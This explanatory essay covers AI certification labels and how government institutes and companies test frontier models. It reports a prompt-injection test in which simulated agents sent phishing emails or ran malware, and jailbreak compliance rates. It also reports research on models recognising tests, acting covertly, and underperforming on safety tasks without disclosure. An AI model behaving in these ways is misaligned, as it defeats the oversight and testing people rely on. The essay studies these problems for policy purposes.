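A certificate can affect the public only if people notice it and change what they think or do. Scharowski and colleagues studied this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) by interviewing 12 people and surveying 302 whose demographics matched census data. Labels significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The effects were larger when the stakes were high.

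The interviews suggest that a label can ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but does less to ease worries about how well the AI performs. That is a sensible reaction to a certificate for good management. But it means that a label may leave patients unsure whether the AI's advice is right, which is what they care about most.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals had less effect in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a preregistered online experiment. Seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among those who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

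The two studies are compatible if a label increases trust mainly through its issuer's reputation. A well-known public authority could then increase trust a great deal with a superficial check, while an unknown laboratory with an excellent test might not increase it at all. Both studies measured what people reported about systems described to them, not what they did over months of use. A patient who says she would trust a certified chatbot may stop trusting it after one odd answer, or may never notice the label.

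### When a label raises trust too much

How much a label should raise trust depends on how often bad systems get one. Suppose 70 per cent of medical chatbots are safe enough. An assessor certifies 90 per cent of the safe ones and, because the check is weak, 60 per cent of the others. If every company applies, the share of certified chatbots that are safe is

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 78 per cent

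The label therefore justifies eight percentage points of extra confidence. A patient who becomes almost certain that a certified chatbot is safe has been misled, even if every statement on the certificate is true.

The share of certified chatbots that are safe can also fall below 70 per cent if makers of unsafe chatbots are more likely to apply. Suppose 80 per cent of them seek the label, but only 40 per cent of the makers of safe chatbots do, because their reputation is already good. Then only 64 per cent of certified chatbots are safe, and the label is a reason to trust a chatbot slightly less.

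A certificate doesn't guarantee that its holder is trustworthy, as privacy seals for websites showed. Edelman reported in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. Accreditation and compulsory surveillance audits should make such lapses less likely under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but customers may still mistake a well-run organisation for a well-tested product.

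A jobseeker who sees the CE marking on hiring software may assume that a public authority has approved the product, when only the provider has assessed it. The marking does mean that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for its claims, which is valuable if the authorities check some of them.

Clearer wording would remove some of the confusion with little effort. A patient who reads "Certified AI" may trust the hospital chatbot's advice. She would have a reason to confirm the fasting time with a nurse if the label instead said, "An independent auditor checked how this hospital manages its AI but did not test the chatbot's answers."

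## How government institutes test the most capable models

The hospital's chatbot runs on a general model from another company, and the same model may write software for a bank and run an agent for a gym member. A few government institutes test such models directly, because some of the worst harms do not depend on any one application. The institutes worry most about severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

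When an institute tests whether a model can break into computer networks, a low score is reassuring, but it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. They therefore give the model good tools, several attempts and carefully written instructions, to find out what a skilled attacker could get it to do.

There is also no agreed pass mark. The ability to find flaws in software helps people who repair it as well as people who attack it, so a high score does not show whether a company should release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk first among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

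### Capabilities, safeguards and help to people

A capability test gives the model increasingly difficult tasks in a closed environment, such as finding flaws that testers have planted in a practice network. The result shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not whether anyone will use it that way.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch some of those the models don't refuse. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past these defences. Effort is more informative than a pass or fail because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. For biological misuse, this took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours would discourage a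 casual user, but probably not a determined group, and anyone who finds a method can share it.

An uplift study measures whether the model makes a person more dangerous, which neither test shows because the person might have found the same information in a library. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it. The model appears to double the success rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 percentage points. A larger study would narrow that interval, but the company may replace the model before researchers have recruited and trained the participants.

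### From threat to result: a US test of DeepSeek

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models.

CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over AI agents through hidden instructions. It gave simulated agents ordinary tasks, planted malicious instructions and counted how often the agents followed them. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents that used leading US models. In the simulation, some agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details.

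CAISI also tested safeguards by making openly malicious requests with a common technique for overriding refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

These figures are a good reason not to build an agent on the bare DeepSeek model. They are less informative about a finished application, because a developer can add filters, and a compliance rate does not measure how useful the answers would be to a criminal. CAISI was not a neutral tester either, and the US Commerce Secretary used its results to argue against relying on foreign AI. Still, CAISI described its methods, and a sceptic can download the same models and repeat much of the work.

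Downloadable models also limit how long a safeguard on a closed model protects the public. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the cyber capabilities of open and closed models and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a closed model is released with a dangerous skill, defenders may therefore have four to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The gap may have narrowed less than it appears, because the two ranges overlap and the latest one is based on two models.

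### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Needham and colleagues examined part of this assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test transcript about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

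*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information, in 13 per cent of test runs. Special training cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the models were less likely to act covertly when they were aware of being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

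A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test, its true rate of bad behaviour is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But if it recognises 240 of the runs as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 are evidence about normal use, and the limit rises to about 5 per cent. If it recognises every run, the test provides no evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. NIST's statistical methods cannot correct for this, because more prompts of the same kind would only produce more runs that the model recognises.

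A model can also perform below its ability. OpenAI reported such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent in matched tasks presented as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The tasks did not test dangerous skills, but a tester who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third.

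Testers can therefore trust high scores more than low ones. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so, unless the answer had leaked into its training data. If it fails, testers need further evidence that it was trying before they conclude that it lacks the skill.

AISI and its partners looked for ways to get that evidence in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. However, further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the underperforming models' full ability. This training sometimes improved the other models too, so it is a poor way to catch an underperformer, but that matters little to an institute that mainly wants to know what a model can do.

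Testers can also make tasks more like real work, describe the same task in different ways and compare the scores, look in the model's written reasoning for references to possibly being tested, and check results against records of real use. Several of these methods need far more access than a paying customer gets, and most institutes can only ask for that access.

### Four institutes and their powers

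| | Legal basis | Access before release | Publication | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statutory powers | Voluntary | Publishes research and some test results | None |
| US centre, formerly CAISI | Division of the Commerce Department | Voluntary | Stopped publishing in 2026 | None of its own, but the department can use export controls |
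| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre that the government designated in 2024 | Voluntary | Publishes research | None |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | No routine test, but the European Commission can demand access for an evaluation | Must protect trade secrets | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The EU has the clearest powers. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself if the company's documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk, and it can appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine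 the company. But a company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the first government test may come after the release.

Singapore's institute, at Nanyang Technological University, has no comparable powers. It works mostly on research and methods, for example in the joint exercise on testing agents.

The UK's institute is better known for testing models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But they warn that the institute's early access is under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests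 that British access may now depend partly on the US. The UK government also promised to consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to prepare for emergencies involving AI agents.

In the United States, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a testing scheme and rules out compulsory licences. Under the order, agencies must develop classified benchmarks of AI's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

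Ten days after the order, the government restricted two models that were already on the market. According to Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026), it told Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Those terms would have cut off British testers too. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), and the company disputed the reasoning.

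The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The US government can therefore block a model in practice, but it used that power here without publishing a test result or pass mark that other developers could learn from.

In late July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Days later, the White House finalized the details of its voluntary cyber tests but did not explain the metrics or how it would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information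 on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group.

Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for a company's test prompts. But the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the models, since they don't depend on money from developers. This would take more time and money, but it would provide an independent check on the NSA's judgement without publishing the tasks.

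CAISI has lost much of its public role. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more influence and money. Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right without published results.

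### Testers inside the companies

Companies have also invited private testers to examine their models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

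OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four organisations are more likely than one to notice different problems, while METR's broad access at Anthropic means its staff may come across something nobody thought to put in a scope.

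Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their regulator can order changes. METR can publish a worrying report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

Redactions and delays can make a report less useful. A reader can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or the most important finding, so it would help if the testers stated in each report how many passages the company had removed and whether they thought the removals changed the overall impression. If a report is delayed by three months, few people may still use the model it describes.

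The White House is relying on a similar arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls after a roundtable with President Trump in late September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors the companies choose and pay will face the same conflict of interest as commercial testers of hiring software. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their commitments.

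### Voluntary access or compulsory testing

Voluntary access has let institutes start work without waiting for a law. A company that trusts its testers may also share more than a statute would require, such as early versions of a model or the help of its engineers. Because nobody agrees on what counts as a pass, legislators could easily require tests that are out of date within a year.

British Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing in December because unilateral rules could restrict access to foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Most leading developers are in the United States and China, and one that disliked a British test could launch elsewhere first. This is a serious concern for a medium-sized market, but a much weaker argument against compulsory testing in the United States,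 where many of those developers are based.

The argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary cooperation fails when a government needs it most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagree about safety. A company with a troubling model has the most to lose from an outside test, and in Britain it can decline one. Under a voluntary scheme, careful companies also face delays that their competitors avoid.

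Support for mandatory testing has grown in the US Congress since the summer. In October Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three detailed proposals that existed by early December. Each proposal would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

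| Proposal | Who would test | Rules for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct view of the models and avoid the problem of companies paying their own testers. But it would need many more skilled staff than a centre with $10 million a year can employ. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

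Governments could also pass laws requiring developers to let an institute test a model before release, report serious incidents and respond publicly to the institute's findings, without making release depend on the institute's approval. This would not require an agreed pass mark. A government would still need an emergency power to stop a dangerous release, ideally with a duty to give reasons and a quick route of appeal, both of which would have been useful in June.

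Reynolds's warning may soon be tested in Europe, where the Commission has had compulsory powers since August. The British argument will look weaker if developers keep releasing their best models there at the same time as elsewhere, and stronger if they start to hold models back. Even in that second case, though, a country that followed Europe's example would have more leverage because it would not be acting alone.
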